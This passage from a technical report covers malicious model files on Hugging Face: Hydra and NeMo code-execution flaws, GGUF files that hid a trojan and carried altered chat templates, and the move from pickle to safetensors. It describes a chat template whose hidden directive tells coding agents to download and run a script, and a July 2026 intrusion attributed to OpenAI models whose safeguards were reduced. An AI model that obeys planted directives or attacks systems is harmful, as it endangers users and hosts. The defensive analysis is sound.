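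Unit 42's account of the fixes shows why checking names is difficult. Hydra's developers have written a list of forbidden functions, but an attacker can reach the same functions under other names. For example, Python's enum module imports the module containing eval, the function that runs text as code, so "enum.bltns.eval" reaches it without matching the list. A list of permitted prefixes has a similar weakness, because "nemo.core.classes.common.os.system" starts like the name of a part of NeMo but refers to the function that runs operating-system commands. NeMo 2.3.2 therefore imports the named object and checks what it is before calling it.

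In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. These are not necessarily all vulnerable, since a library can use Hydra without passing it anything from a downloaded file.

### How often attackers use these routes

The disclosed flaws prove that a safetensors repository could run code without permission. They give almost no evidence of how often anyone did this, because researchers found them by reading source code and demonstrated them with their own files. Unit 42 found no malicious models using the FlexTok, Uni2TS or NeMo flaws. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-45804*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists only proof-of-concept attacks for the Diffusers timing flaw. CISA lists the same for the LightGlue flaw, but it made that assessment on the day the flaw was published, when there had been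 little time for evidence of attacks to appear.

Searches of public repositories provide somewhat better evidence. In *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 150,000 repository names on Hugging Face and used simple rules to look for suspicious configuration entries. The rules flagged 35,761 repositories just for naming a different repository in their configuration. Such an entry is usually harmless, because Transformers uses it to record which model somebody started from. Ding and colleagues examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories with a language model and by hand, and judged only two malicious. Even those two may have been demonstrations, since one belonged to an account called HuggingWorm.

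Siddiq and colleagues scanned the custom code itself. Their tools produced many alerts but no clear evidence of malware:

- One tool reported about 10,000 hard-coded passwords on Hugging Face. It looks for variables with words like "token" in their names, which are everywhere in code for language models.
- A malware scanner matched 2,562 repositories, but 83 percent of its matches were for a 3D graphics format.
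- Another tool found 494 uses of Python's function for evaluating text as code. This is risky but often has an innocent purpose.

Static scans like these can miss disguised code. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) instead ran 145,000 models and recorded what they did to the operating system. Of the 105,000 that were uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, 41 behaved maliciously, or about one in 2,600. The paper describes only two of them as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the others were tests or demonstrations. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the computer and was downloaded 108 times in the three days before the scan caught it. These figures cover every kind of malicious model, so they do not show how common attacks through custom code are.

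Attackers also have easier options than exploiting these flaws. Pluto Security cites a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which contained malware that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Users had to start a script themselves to run the malware. The repository had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but how many users ran the script is unknown.

An intrusion in July 2026 shows that a capable attacker will use such routes. Zaban and Shani write that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing to run code on its servers, and that the intruder then stole credentials and reached several internal systems. OpenAI later attributed the attack to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation. The attack did not involve loading a model, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.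 But the cause was similar, since software treated files from a repository as plain data when they could make it run code.

### Reducing the risk

Users can avoid custom code by choosing models whose architecture is already in the library. Developers in the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues studied often asked for this. Library code has passed the maintainers' review, and one copy serves every checkpoint. However, someone must write and maintain the code for each architecture, so support for new models may be delayed. Avoiding custom code also would not have stopped the kernel attack, which worked with an ordinary Llama model. The main remedy for flaws of that kind is to install the fixed version of the library.

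If a model needs custom code, the user can review that code and then pin the revision, which means telling the library to load one exact version. According to Hugging Face's documentation, Transformers loads the newest version on the repository's main branch by default, so it could load code that changed after the review. Pinning to a commit hash, which identifies one saved state of the repository, prevents both this and the Diffusers timing attack.

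Pinning a version does not make it safe, and if an auto_map entry refers to a second repository, the user has to pin that repository separately. Reviewers also have to look beyond the obvious Python files, because the attacks above depended on a file called None.py, one line of config.json, or code in a repository that the user never opened. Few users would have recognized the kernel entry as dangerous without knowing how Transformers handled it.

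Isolating the loading process, which llama.cpp's maintainers also advise, protects against all these routes. Pluto Security recommends loading models in a container with no access to the host's credentials, no outbound network connection and few permissions to read or write files. Code that runs there can reach little worth stealing and cannot easily send it out. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Jeremy Powell, security chief of the software company Sumo Logic, also recommends controlling outbound traffic and protecting credentials.

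The model has to stay isolated after loading, because its custom code runs whenever it processes an input. This is inconvenient for an application that needs access to customer data or other services. Loading a model once in a container to check for malicious behavior is less demanding, and Ali and Case's system took a median of 12.3 seconds per model. But their system tests each model on an input that the system generates, so it can miss malicious code that activates only on a particular date or in response to a particular phrase.

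## Malware found in GGUF files on Hugging Face in November 2026

On November 26, 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious GGUF files, uploaded from two accounts. By the next day, the five repositories had 2,428 downloads. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published under the project name Malspark, describes the scan and both attacks.

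Both attacks relied on altered chat templates, a technique Fogel had demonstrated on a test model in 2025, and needed a person or an AI agent to run a command. Loading the files did not run any malware, and neither attack used a bug in a GGUF reader.

| Repository | Downloads by November 27 | What the attacker added |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | 1,488 | A Windows program, and later a template that made the model offer a command to start it |
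| Mir2k/Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | 458 | The same program in compressed form, and later a similar template |
| Three repositories from timdedid with identical models | 482 in total | A template with hidden instructions for coding agents |

### How the scan worked

GGUF files were in 226,310 of the repositories and held 2.56 petabytes of weights. Downloading them all over a one-gigabit connection would take about eight months. *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), from the Japanese site Local Model Watch, reports that Düzgün instead used range requests, which fetch only part of a file, to read the headers and ends of files.

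A scanner needs only the header of a GGUF file to detect extra data at the end, because it can calculate where the last tensor ends and compare that with the file's length. The two-tensor GGUF file in the earlier example should be 224 bytes long. If the hub lists it as 300 bytes, the last 76 belong to no tensor.

Düzgün also analyzed 572,184 chat templates without running them, then excluded security tests and research samples by hand. This step greatly lowers the count because researchers have uploaded many suspicious templates as demonstrations. The developers of *c4nary*, another GGUF scanner, flagged 28 of the 192,032 repositories they checked, and all 28 looked like tests or research samples. Sorting by hand requires judgment, since an attacker could label a malicious repository as a test.

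### A Windows program after the last tensor

The attacker created the Mir2k account on November 22 and uploaded the two models that day and on November 24. Both were "uncensored", meaning someone had removed their safety restrictions. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) counts more than 6,500 such models on the hub in July. They make good bait because they often don't come from the original developer, so users are used to getting them from strangers.

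The attacker placed an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the last tensor in each file. Software such as llama.cpp and LM Studio ignores that part of a GGUF file, so the models loaded and generated text normally. In one file, the attacker added about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that scanners use to recognize Windows software.

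Both chat templates were clean at first. On November 26, the attacker replaced them with templates that added a hidden system message in French. The message instructed the model to start every reply with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the program from the model file on disk and started it.

The attacker changed the templates again about nine hours later. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the first version looked for the model at a fixed location in the Downloads folder, while the second searched the user's whole profile. The attacker had presumably realized that many people keep their models elsewhere.

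Because of the delay, someone who inspected a template on November 24 would have found nothing wrong. Copies from before November 26 contain the program but not the instruction to offer the command, so pinning the earlier version would have kept out only the instruction.

The program, called ollie, is a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the victim's computer. Düzgün found functions in its code for stealing browser passwords, targeting cryptocurrency wallets, and recording keystrokes, the screen and the webcam. The program also mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. Most of its size comes from a bundled copy of Tor, software for anonymous communication, which it uses to contact the attacker.

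According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Hugging Face, according to its documentation, scans only files smaller than 2 gigabytes for viruses. A model with 9 billion weights, like the more popular of the two, takes about 5 gigabytes in the Q4_0 format, so the hub would not scan a file of that size.

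### Hidden instructions for coding agents

The timdedid account published three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on November 21 and 22, under names that suggested uncensored models for cybersecurity work. These files had no hidden program. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive for an agent to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window.

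The user did not have to copy anything, and the trigger phrase is so common that an ordinary question could set off the attack. But the attack could succeed only if the model followed the directive and was controlling an agent with access to PowerShell, so a model in a chat program without such tools could not run the script. An agent that asks for approval before each command would give the user a chance to refuse.

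Düzgün could not obtain the script, so nobody but the attackers seems to know what it would have done. According to ThreatRoundup, the script was hosted on a compromised WordPress site, which suggests that the site's owner was also a victim.

### Why safetensors would block only half the method

Hugging Face's safetensors reader would reject a file with a program after the last tensor because of the size rule it has enforced since Trail of Bits' 2023 audit.

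The rule works because the model won't load, so the user never sees a reply containing the command. An attacker can still upload such a file, and a PowerShell command can still extract the program.

An attacker could still put the program in a declared tensor, which the header would list, but hiding it among real weights would be less conspicuous. EvilModel, a 2021 study that Düzgün cites, stored malware in the low bits of a model's weights. In laboratory tests with GGUF, Düzgün also hid data in enlarged padding and in blocks of quantized weights with a scale of zero, where every weight comes out as zero whatever values the file stores. Safetensors allows no padding between tensors, but Hugging Face does not check the tensors' values, so the format offers no general protection against data hidden in weights.

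The rule also doesn't apply to chat templates, which are in a separate file in safetensors models, so an attacker could use the timdedid template with safetensors weights almost unchanged. The Mir2k attack would need a different way to deliver the program, such as a command that downloads it from a website. That would be less convenient, since the website could disappear and security software might notice the download.

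llama.cpp could adopt a similar rule without changing the GGUF format, because its reader already calculates where the tensor data ends. Düzgün's report recommends that hubs and the programs that run models reject files with unnecessary data after the last tensor. Such a rule would have made both Mir2k models unusable but would not have affected the timdedid models. A trusted template supplied by the user would have disarmed both attacks, though the Windows program would still be on the disk.

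### The response and a remaining copy

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, November 28, 2026). Cornelißen confirmed through the hub's API on November 29 that they were disabled. Disabling them prevents new downloads but does not remove files that people have already downloaded.

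A copy of the timdedid model was still available on November 29 from Ollama's public library, where its page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen compared its SHA-256 hash with the one Düzgün had published, without downloading the model. The hashes matched, so the Ollama file was almost certainly the same one. The scan did not include Ollama's library, and the 173 downloads are not part of the 2,428.

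### How well the evidence supports the report

The scan and the analysis of the trojan both come from one researcher, Düzgün, who also publishes gguf-radar, a tool for detecting such files. Attention to the threat helps promote the tool, so independent confirmation is desirable. However, the tool is free and open source, and Düzgün also published file hashes and detection rules that others can check.

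Cornelißen's hash comparison independently confirms that a file matching Düzgün's description was public, and Hugging Face's decision to disable the repositories supports the finding that they were harmful. Neither confirms what the trojan can do. Local Model Watch labeled the report unconfirmed on November 29 because Hugging Face had not officially verified it, and much of the other coverage repeats Düzgün's analysis.

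The "2400+ Victims" in the report's title is misleading. Düzgün acknowledges in the text that the hub counts downloads, not people, and that the number of affected users could be lower. Downloading one of these models did not infect a computer, and the number of people who ran the PowerShell command, or whose agents ran the script, is unknown.

Many Mir2k downloads probably lacked the trigger. The scan took place on the day the attacker changed the templates. The five models together had 1,502 downloads at that point and gained 926 by the next day. Even if all 926 were of the Mir2k models, at least 1,020 of the Mir2k models' 1,946 downloads had happened by the time of the scan. People who downloaded the files before the change would have seen the command only if they later got the new version.

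Faisal cites an independent count of 2,807 downloads on November 28. Some of the later downloads may have come from security researchers examining the files. Attackers can also inflate download counts. In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), HiddenLayer judged that that malicious repository's count was probably inflated.

The scan may also have missed malicious files. Düzgün's scan covered 572,184 templates, far fewer than the 1.8 million GGUF files that Fogel and colleagues counted. The difference may be because many files have no template or share one with other files, but the scan may have covered only some of the files in each repository, as Hodgkinson's survey probably did. A scanner that examines templates without running them can also miss instructions with unfamiliar wording, a weakness that *c4nary*'s developers acknowledge in their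 own tool.

Hodgkinson's survey and *c4nary*'s remote scans could not have found a program like the one in the Mir2k files, because neither method reads the end of a large file.

### What one in 45,000 means

Of the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, five were malicious, or about one in 45,000. Dividing by all 3.27 million repositories would give about one in 650,000, but that would make the attack look rarer because most of those repositories have no GGUF files in which to hide a program.

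The rate does not give the chance that a particular download is malicious. People download some models far more often than others, and somebody looking for uncensored models from new accounts probably faces a higher risk than somebody using an official release. The rate also doesn't measure infections. Only two accounts were responsible for all five repositories, so one more attacker could change the rate considerably.

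The count also covers only one day. All five repositories appeared in the six days before the scan, and Hugging Face disabled them within a few days after it. A scan a week earlier would have missed both attacks, and a one-day scan cannot count malicious files that Hugging Face has already removed.

This rate does not include other kinds of malicious repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack that the security company JFrog found on November 24, two days before Düzgün's scan. The attacker used a model's configuration to select malicious Python files, which ran if a user loaded the model with trust_remote_code enabled. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

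## How libraries and hubs moved from pickle to safetensors

The malware in GGUF files did not use pickle, but pickle is still the simpler way to attack anyone whose software loads it. Between 2022 and 2026, Hugging Face gradually changed its libraries to read and write safetensors instead. Few popular new models now include pickle files, but developers who adopted safetensors for older models nearly always left the pickle file in place.

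### The change of defaults

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 23, 2022 | Hugging Face releases safetensors |
| November 7, 2022 | Its conversion tool makes the first recorded request to add a safetensors copy to a repository |
| March 2023 | The tool gets its own account, SFconvertbot |
| May 2023 | Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI announce that safetensors will become their default |
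| June 2023 | Transformers 4.30.0 installs safetensors automatically |
| November 2023 | Transformers 4.35.0 saves models as safetensors by default |
| January 26, 2026 | Transformers 5.0.0 removes the option to save pickle files |
| March 2026 | Hugging Face contributes safetensors to the Linux Foundation |

Hugging Face switched Transformers to loading safetensors files before switching it to saving them. If Transformers had started saving in the new format in 2022, many people could not have opened the files. In the May 2023 announcement, EleutherAI and its partners said that saving would change "in a few months", once enough users had the safetensors library to load new models even on fairly old versions of Transformers.

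At that point, Transformers already preferred safetensors files, but only if the user had installed the safetensors package separately. *pypi transformers 4.30.0*, a copy of that version's release notes, lists safetensors as a core dependency, so installing Transformers now installed it too. Users who loaded a repository containing both pickle and safetensors files would then get the safetensors copy by default.

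Version 4.35.0 made the corresponding change to saving. According to *pypi transformers 4.35.0*, the library's usual saving function would now write PyTorch models to safetensors files by default, though developers could still get a pickle file by setting `safe_serialization` to false. Hugging Face also asked users to watch for warnings about missing weights and for models that gave random results after reloading, so it evidently expected the change to break some models.

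Hugging Face's library for working with its hub also saves safetensors by default, and Hugging Face recommends this for security in the library's documentation. In sentence-transformers, a library for comparing texts, several components could only save and load a pickle file named pytorch_model.bin, so a model could have its main weights in safetensors and still need pickle for a smaller part, such as an extra layer at the end. A change proposed on GitHub made safetensors the default for these components too.

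Transformers kept the option to save pickle files until version 5.0.0, which overctrl's *release notes* (2026) describe as the library's first major release in five years. Removing the option broke some programs that used it. *The Breaking Change* (alm0stsurely, 2026) describes repairing LlamaFactory, a popular program for fine-tuning language models (training them further for a particular purpose). LlamaFactory always passed the option to Transformers, so exporting a model to the hub failed with an error even when the user wanted safetensors. The fix passes the option only to older versions of Transformers.

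In Transformers' own saving functions, "safety is no longer optional", as alm0stsurely puts it, but a developer can still save the same weights with PyTorch's function, which uses pickle by default.

Hugging Face contributed safetensors to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in March 2026, according to the PyTorch Foundation's page for the format. The public announcement, the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), followed on April 8. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, and companies other than Hugging Face can help govern the project. Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the daily work. All of the adoption described below happened before the transfer.

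### Safetensors in older repositories

Casey and colleagues studied how developers of existing models responded to the new format. In August 2024, they obtained a list of 996,939 model repositories on Hugging Face. They kept those created before September 2022 and last modified in 2024 that contained at least one model file. This left 1,034 repositories, or 1,032 after excluding two with restricted access.

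The sampled repositories had 17,773 commits (saved sets of changes), of which 4,889 added or changed model files. The researchers retrieved each repository as it was at each of these commits and identified the format of every model file from its contents. For example, they classified a file as safetensors if it began with an eight-byte length followed by valid JSON. This is more reliable than using file names, because a file whose name ends in ".bin" could be in almost any format.

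They found that 418 of the 4,889 commits, or 9 percent, added safetensors files. The first three came six days after the format's release and were for the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One contributor to the safetensors project made all three.

Almost all the others came from Hugging Face's conversion tool. The tool creates a safetensors copy of a PyTorch model and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that the repository's owner can merge, close or ignore. Merging these requests produced 400 of the 418 commits (95.7 percent).

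Only 18 commits added safetensors in another way, and most of those came after November 2023, when Transformers began saving safetensors by default. The new default is a likely explanation, though Casey and colleagues do not make this connection. A developer who updated Transformers and saved a model as usual would have produced a safetensors file without deciding to switch.

The 9 percent figure understates adoption, because a repository needs only one commit to add safetensors but may have many others that change model files. Casey and colleagues report that 394 repositories, or 98.7 percent of those that used the conversion tool, kept their old PyTorch files. So about 399 repositories, or 39 percent of the sample, used the tool, and only about five of them had deleted the old files.

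Figures from Casey and colleagues suggest that developers mostly added safetensors alongside PyTorch's pickle-based format, although the researchers describe it as a replacement. PyTorch's format was the most common in every year from 2019 to 2024, but safetensors began to gain ground in 2023. Adding a safetensors copy to a repository with one PyTorch file halves PyTorch's share of the files without removing the pickle file.

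The sample also has a selection problem, because merging a request from the conversion tool modifies a repository. An otherwise abandoned repository entered the sample if its owner merged such a request in 2024, but not if the owner ignored it. The 39 percent figure is therefore probably too high for old repositories in general, although the sample also excludes repositories that adopted safetensors in 2023 and did not change afterward.

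On a single day, March 27, 2024, the tool accounted for 131 conversions, almost a third of the 418 commits. Casey and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face had released a new version of the tool after HiddenLayer disclosed in February that conversions could be hijacked, but they found no firm evidence for this. One organization merging requests for many of its models at once would explain the peak equally well.

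The sample contains only repositories from before safetensors existed, so it cannot show which format developers chose for new models. It also counts an unused model the same as one that millions of people download. The researchers did not look for GGUF files.

### Requests that nobody answered

Casey and colleagues also looked for the conversion tool's requests across the whole hub, not just in the 1,032 older repositories, and collected about 43,600 from 35,094 repositories. Owners had merged 13.9 percent of the requests, 83.5 percent were still open, and the remaining 2.6 percent had been closed without merging.

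The share of requests merged rose from 12.7 percent for 2023 to 30.6 percent for 2024. The share was 93 percent for Hugging Face staff, while 84.3 percent of the requests involving other developers stayed open. Casey and colleagues conclude that most developers either do not trust the tool or do not want to use it.

Neglect seems a better explanation for most of the open requests. Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so many owners received unsolicited requests, sometimes for models they no longer maintained. An owner who objected to a request could have closed it, but very few did. Some repositories also received more than one request, so a duplicate could remain open after the owner had merged another.

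To learn why developers hesitated, the researchers read the 27 requests with at least two comments from people. The main concern was whether the converted model still worked. Some developers reported crashes while loading, missing files or worse performance. One found that the converted file produced the ordinary model's output instead of the refined version's. These cases show that some conversions failed, but not how often, because people are more likely to comment when something goes wrong.

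One developer questioned the purpose of safetensors. Hugging Face's developers replied by describing what an attacker could do with a pickle file, especially after stealing the login of someone at a company whose models many people use. Another developer valued safetensors less for its safety than for its much faster loading.

The researchers then searched for discussions on Stack Overflow and in closed GitHub pull requests, and added 24 threads from the conversion tool's discussion board. After removing irrelevant results, they had 418 items, coincidentally the same as the number of safetensors commits. Two of the researchers sorted the items by subject. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

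In many of the discussions, developers asked practical questions, such as how to load or convert a safetensors file. Some developers contrasted the format with pickle and its security problems. Others reported errors, such as failed installations and models that behaved differently after conversion. One developer turned safetensors off because the model could not be saved in that format.

These discussions are poor evidence of what most developers think. The researchers chose a sample size for a 5 percent margin of error, which assumes random sampling, but they selected the items whose wording was closest to the phrase "model serialization safetensors". They also do not report how many items concerned each subject, so readers cannot tell from the study whether developers cared more about safety or speed.

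### Downloads of popular models

At ten points between January 2023 and March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined every Hugging Face repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month. They took the 2023 data from two existing collections and gathered the last three sets themselves. The number of such repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661.

In March 2025, 44.9 percent of these repositories contained at least one pickle file. The other 55.1 percent contained only other formats, such as safetensors and GGUF. Downloads were distributed quite differently:

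| Repositories | Downloads per month |
|---|---|
| Pickle and safetensors | 1.70 billion |
| Pickle only | More than 400 million |
| All with pickle | More than 2.1 billion |

Repositories with only safetensors or only GGUF had far fewer downloads than those with pickle, partly because many heavily used models predate safetensors and later gained a safetensors copy. Many applications still rely on older models such as BERT.

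The share of repositories with only pickle is uncertain. Kellas and colleagues report 21 percent, but they also count 4,553 such repositories, which would be 27 percent of 16,661, and they do not explain the difference. By either figure, at least a fifth of popular repositories had no safetensors copy. These repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

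Kellas and colleagues emphasize that downloads of pickle models were increasing, but this does not mean that pickle's share was growing. The number of repositories above their threshold grew sevenfold during the study, so downloads in general were rising quickly.

They also identified formats by file extension, which is less reliable than the method Casey and colleagues used. A file ending in ".bin" may not be a pickle, and a repository may include a pickle that holds leftover training information instead of weights.

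### Why downloading a mixed repository may not load pickle

The 1.70 billion monthly downloads of repositories with both formats can include downloads in which the user never loaded a pickle file. When a repository contains both model.safetensors and pytorch_model.bin, a recent version of Transformers downloads the safetensors file and not the pickle file. The hub still adds one to the repository's download count.

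Even if the user downloads the whole repository first, Transformers loads the safetensors copy by default. The pickle file takes up disk space but does not run.

Some users may still load pickle files. Those with a version of Transformers from before June 2023 may not have the safetensors package. Others may run a script that specifies the pickle file by name, or use a library that supports only pickle. Some libraries, such as older versions of sentence-transformers, may need pickle for part of a model even if its main weights are in safetensors.

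Pickle accounted for between about 19 and 100 percent of the 2.1 billion downloads, depending on how often downloads of mixed repositories led to the safetensors copy. The download data cannot narrow this range, but the lower end is more plausible for people who use Transformers, since the library had preferred safetensors for almost two years by March 2025.

### How the two studies fit together

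Casey and colleagues found that many old repositories had adopted safetensors, while Kellas and colleagues found that pickle remained widespread. Both findings can be true because nearly everyone who converted a model to safetensors kept the original pickle file.

If ten popular repositories contain only pickle, and four of their owners merge a pull request from the conversion tool without deleting anything, Casey and colleagues' measure counts four repositories as having adopted safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues' main measure doesn't change, because all ten still contain pickle. However, the number with only pickle falls from ten to six, and users of Transformers will load safetensors from the other four.

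The share of repositories with *only* pickle is therefore a better measure of progress than the share with any pickle, because those repositories give users no safer choice. The share with any pickle still matters to people whose software loads the pickle file when a safer one is available.

Kellas and colleagues call pickle the "de facto standard for model exchange", while Matt White, the Linux Foundation's technology chief for AI, uses nearly the same words for safetensors in the foundation's announcement. Kellas and colleagues' description is hard to defend even with their own data, because more than half of the popular repositories had no pickle files in March 2025. White's description is more accurate for recent models.

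### Models uploaded since July 2025

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of pickle scanners, examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 1, 2025 and June 30, 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Only 929 of them, or 9.3 percent, contained pickle files.

The researchers found 10,125 files with one of 13 extensions that can indicate pickle. They accepted 8,859 of these as pickle because Hugging Face's scanner had valid results for them. They checked the other 1,266 themselves, for instance by trying to load PyTorch files inside an isolated container. Of those 1,266, 685 were pickle, 580 were not, and one was inaccessible. The total was 9,544 pickle files, or about ten per affected repository.

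An average that high suggests that some repositories hold many versions of a model or checkpoints saved during its training. The 9.3 percent includes repositories that also offer safetensors. Qin and colleagues write that the 9.3 percent "rely on" pickle, but their count shows only that these repositories contain it.

Prominent developers also used pickle. One of the files, published by OpenAI, was in a repository with 7.2 million monthly downloads, and NVIDIA and IBM published popular pickle models too. Hugging Face's scanner labeled 5,840 of the files as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. Qin and colleagues treated all 21 as harmless in their own tests, so the labels are a poor guide to how many files were malicious.

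| Study | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | Old repositories modified in 2024 | Up to August 2024 | About 39% added safetensors through the conversion tool |
| Kellas and colleagues | Popular repositories of any age | March 2025 | 44.9% contained pickle |
| Qin and colleagues | Popular repositories created in the past year | July 2025 to June 2026 | 9.3% contained pickle |

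The 44.9 and 9.3 percent figures come from different samples. Kellas and colleagues counted all models popular at the time, including those from before safetensors, while Qin and colleagues counted only newly added models. The drop therefore does not mean that four-fifths of pickle files disappeared in a year. Differences in how the two studies identified pickle files may also explain some of the gap, but probably not much, because less than 6 percent of the suspected pickle files in the later study turned out not to be pickle.

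If every repository from March 2025 stayed popular and kept its files, roughly 32 percent of popular repositories would contain pickle in mid-2026. That figure combines 7,481 of the 16,661 older repositories with 929 of the 10,023 new ones, for a total of 8,410 out of 26,684. The actual share was probably lower, because the estimate omits models created between March and July 2025 and still counts old models that people stopped using. On these assumptions, pickle's share fell mainly because few of the new models contained it.

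GGUF has grown alongside safetensors without replacing it. In Düzgün's November 2026 scan, about 7 percent of Hugging Face's public model repositories contained GGUF files. That figure includes repositories nobody uses, so it cannot be compared with the shares for popular models.

According to *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025), developers mainly use safetensors to distribute models, and people who run models on their own computers often convert them to GGUF. For their own tests, the researchers downloaded models from Hugging Face and converted them to GGUF with llama.cpp. A popular model may therefore appear once as safetensors in its developer's repository and many times as GGUF in other people's repositories.

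All three adoption studies cover only Hugging Face. Hugging Face says that safetensors is the default for distributing models on its hub "and others", but gives no figures for any other hub. Its statement that "tens of thousands of models" use the format is too vague to calculate what share of models that is.

### What moved adoption

Default settings probably had the largest effect. Most developers ignored the conversion tool's requests, yet few popular models from 2025 and 2026 contain pickle. Developers may have done nothing special in either case, since old pickle files stay in place unless someone replaces them, and Transformers saves new models as safetensors by default.

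No study has isolated the effect of the defaults, and other conditions changed at the same time. *CryptoTensors* notes that developers of leading models began publishing in safetensors. Programs such as vLLM also added direct support for it. Once the software that runs models can read safetensors, a developer has little reason to provide a pickle copy. Popular models published in the format also gave other developers a reason to support it. Casey and colleagues found frequent questions about using safetensors with the image generator Stable Diffusion and with LoRA files, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model.

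Automation was more important for old models. Owners accepted only 13.9 percent of the tool's conversion requests, but that amounted to about 6,000 merges. The tool also did nearly all the conversion in the older repositories that Casey and colleagues examined, where only 18 commits added safetensors by other means. Some owners who would not have converted a model themselves were willing to accept a request that did it for them.

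Speed gave developers a reason to switch that had nothing to do with security. In the 2023 announcement, EleutherAI and its partners claimed that safetensors loaded "around 100x faster on CPU". Andersen and colleagues measured a much smaller advantage in 2026. They saved and loaded training checkpoints, which are copies of a model's state during training, for 11 models:

| Operation | Faster format | Advantage |
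|---|---|---|
| Reading, all 11 models | Safetensors | 1.24 to 1.87 times |
| Writing checkpoints of about 1 GiB or more | Pickle | 1.26 to 1.51 times |
| Writing smaller checkpoints | Safetensors | 1.10 to 1.16 times |

For the largest, an 18 GiB checkpoint of Llama-3.2-3B, safetensors saved 6.28 seconds when reading and cost 7.84 seconds when writing.

The two claims about loading speed may be compatible. On a CPU, a program can appear to have loaded a memory-mapped file before it has read much of the data. Andersen and colleagues measured the time to move complete checkpoints between disk and the memory of an AI accelerator such as a GPU, so their figures are a better guide for people who run large models on GPUs. Saving a few seconds still helps people who often switch between models, as users of image generators do.

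### Why pickle files remain

Owners have little reason to delete old files. Deleting pytorch_model.bin could break scripts that still load it, and keeping it is almost no burden. Casey and colleagues still recommend deletion, both for security and because the two files can end up with different weights. If a developer updates only one file, two people who download the same model can get different results depending on which file their software loads.

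Some models also need more than tensors. Flair and the YOLO libraries save Python objects with the weights, so to switch, their developers would have to write new saving and loading code and keep supporting the old files. Changing a default in Transformers does not affect these libraries, because they have their own saving functions.

PyTorch's restricted loader makes pickle safer to use, but it may also have reduced the pressure to switch to safetensors. mikaylagawarecki described to developers which files the loader accepts without changes. These files are also the easiest to convert to safetensors, but because they still load without an error, their owners have no immediate reason to convert them.

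Kellas and colleagues expected pickle models to remain a risk on Hugging Face for the next few years, partly because so many developers are used to PyTorch. Hugging Face is now working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use safetensors to save models. If safetensors became PyTorch's default, the change would reach developers who never use Transformers, but it would not alter files already on the hub.

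## Converting an existing model and what can go wrong

Converting a pickle file to safetensors requires extracting its tensors, usually by loading the file. If the file is malicious, loading it runs its code on the machine doing the conversion. People who download the safetensors copy avoid this risk because someone else has already loaded the pickle file.

Trail of Bits found this problem in Hugging Face's conversion script during its 2023 audit of the safetensors library, and other tools have it too. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31214* describes a script for shrinking PyTorch files that loads them without the weights_only restriction. The developer of a desktop converter, *Safe and Stable Ckpt2Safetensors Conversion Tool GUI*, warns that it may load pickles and recommends it only for safe models, although these have the least need for conversion. The developer suggests converting online instead,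 and Hugging Face's script includes the same advice for files the user doesn't trust, but this moves the danger to somebody else's computer.

### The steps of a conversion

A careful conversion goes like this:

1. Copy the pickle file to a container or virtual machine that has no passwords on it and no network connection.
2. Load the file with PyTorch's restricted loader.
3. Take out the named tensors. A file from a training run often holds other things too, with the weights in a dictionary called "state_dict".
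4. Find tensors that share memory, and keep one name for each.
5. Write the safetensors file.
6. Read the new file back and compare each tensor with the original, then run both models on the same inputs.
7. Delete the pickle file from the repository.

The restricted loader is enough for ordinary files unless the loader itself has a flaw. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed one such flaw, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), so the converter should use that version or later. Some libraries, such as Flair, turn the restriction off, but setting PyTorch's `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` environment variable turns it back on for every load.

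Kellas and colleagues found that the restricted loader refuses some files. The person converting such a file must either permit the functions it names or load it without the restriction. PyTorch recommends the second option for old files that contain a complete model object. Without the restriction, isolation is the only protection. The machine should convert nothing else afterwards, because code from one pickle could tamper with the next model.

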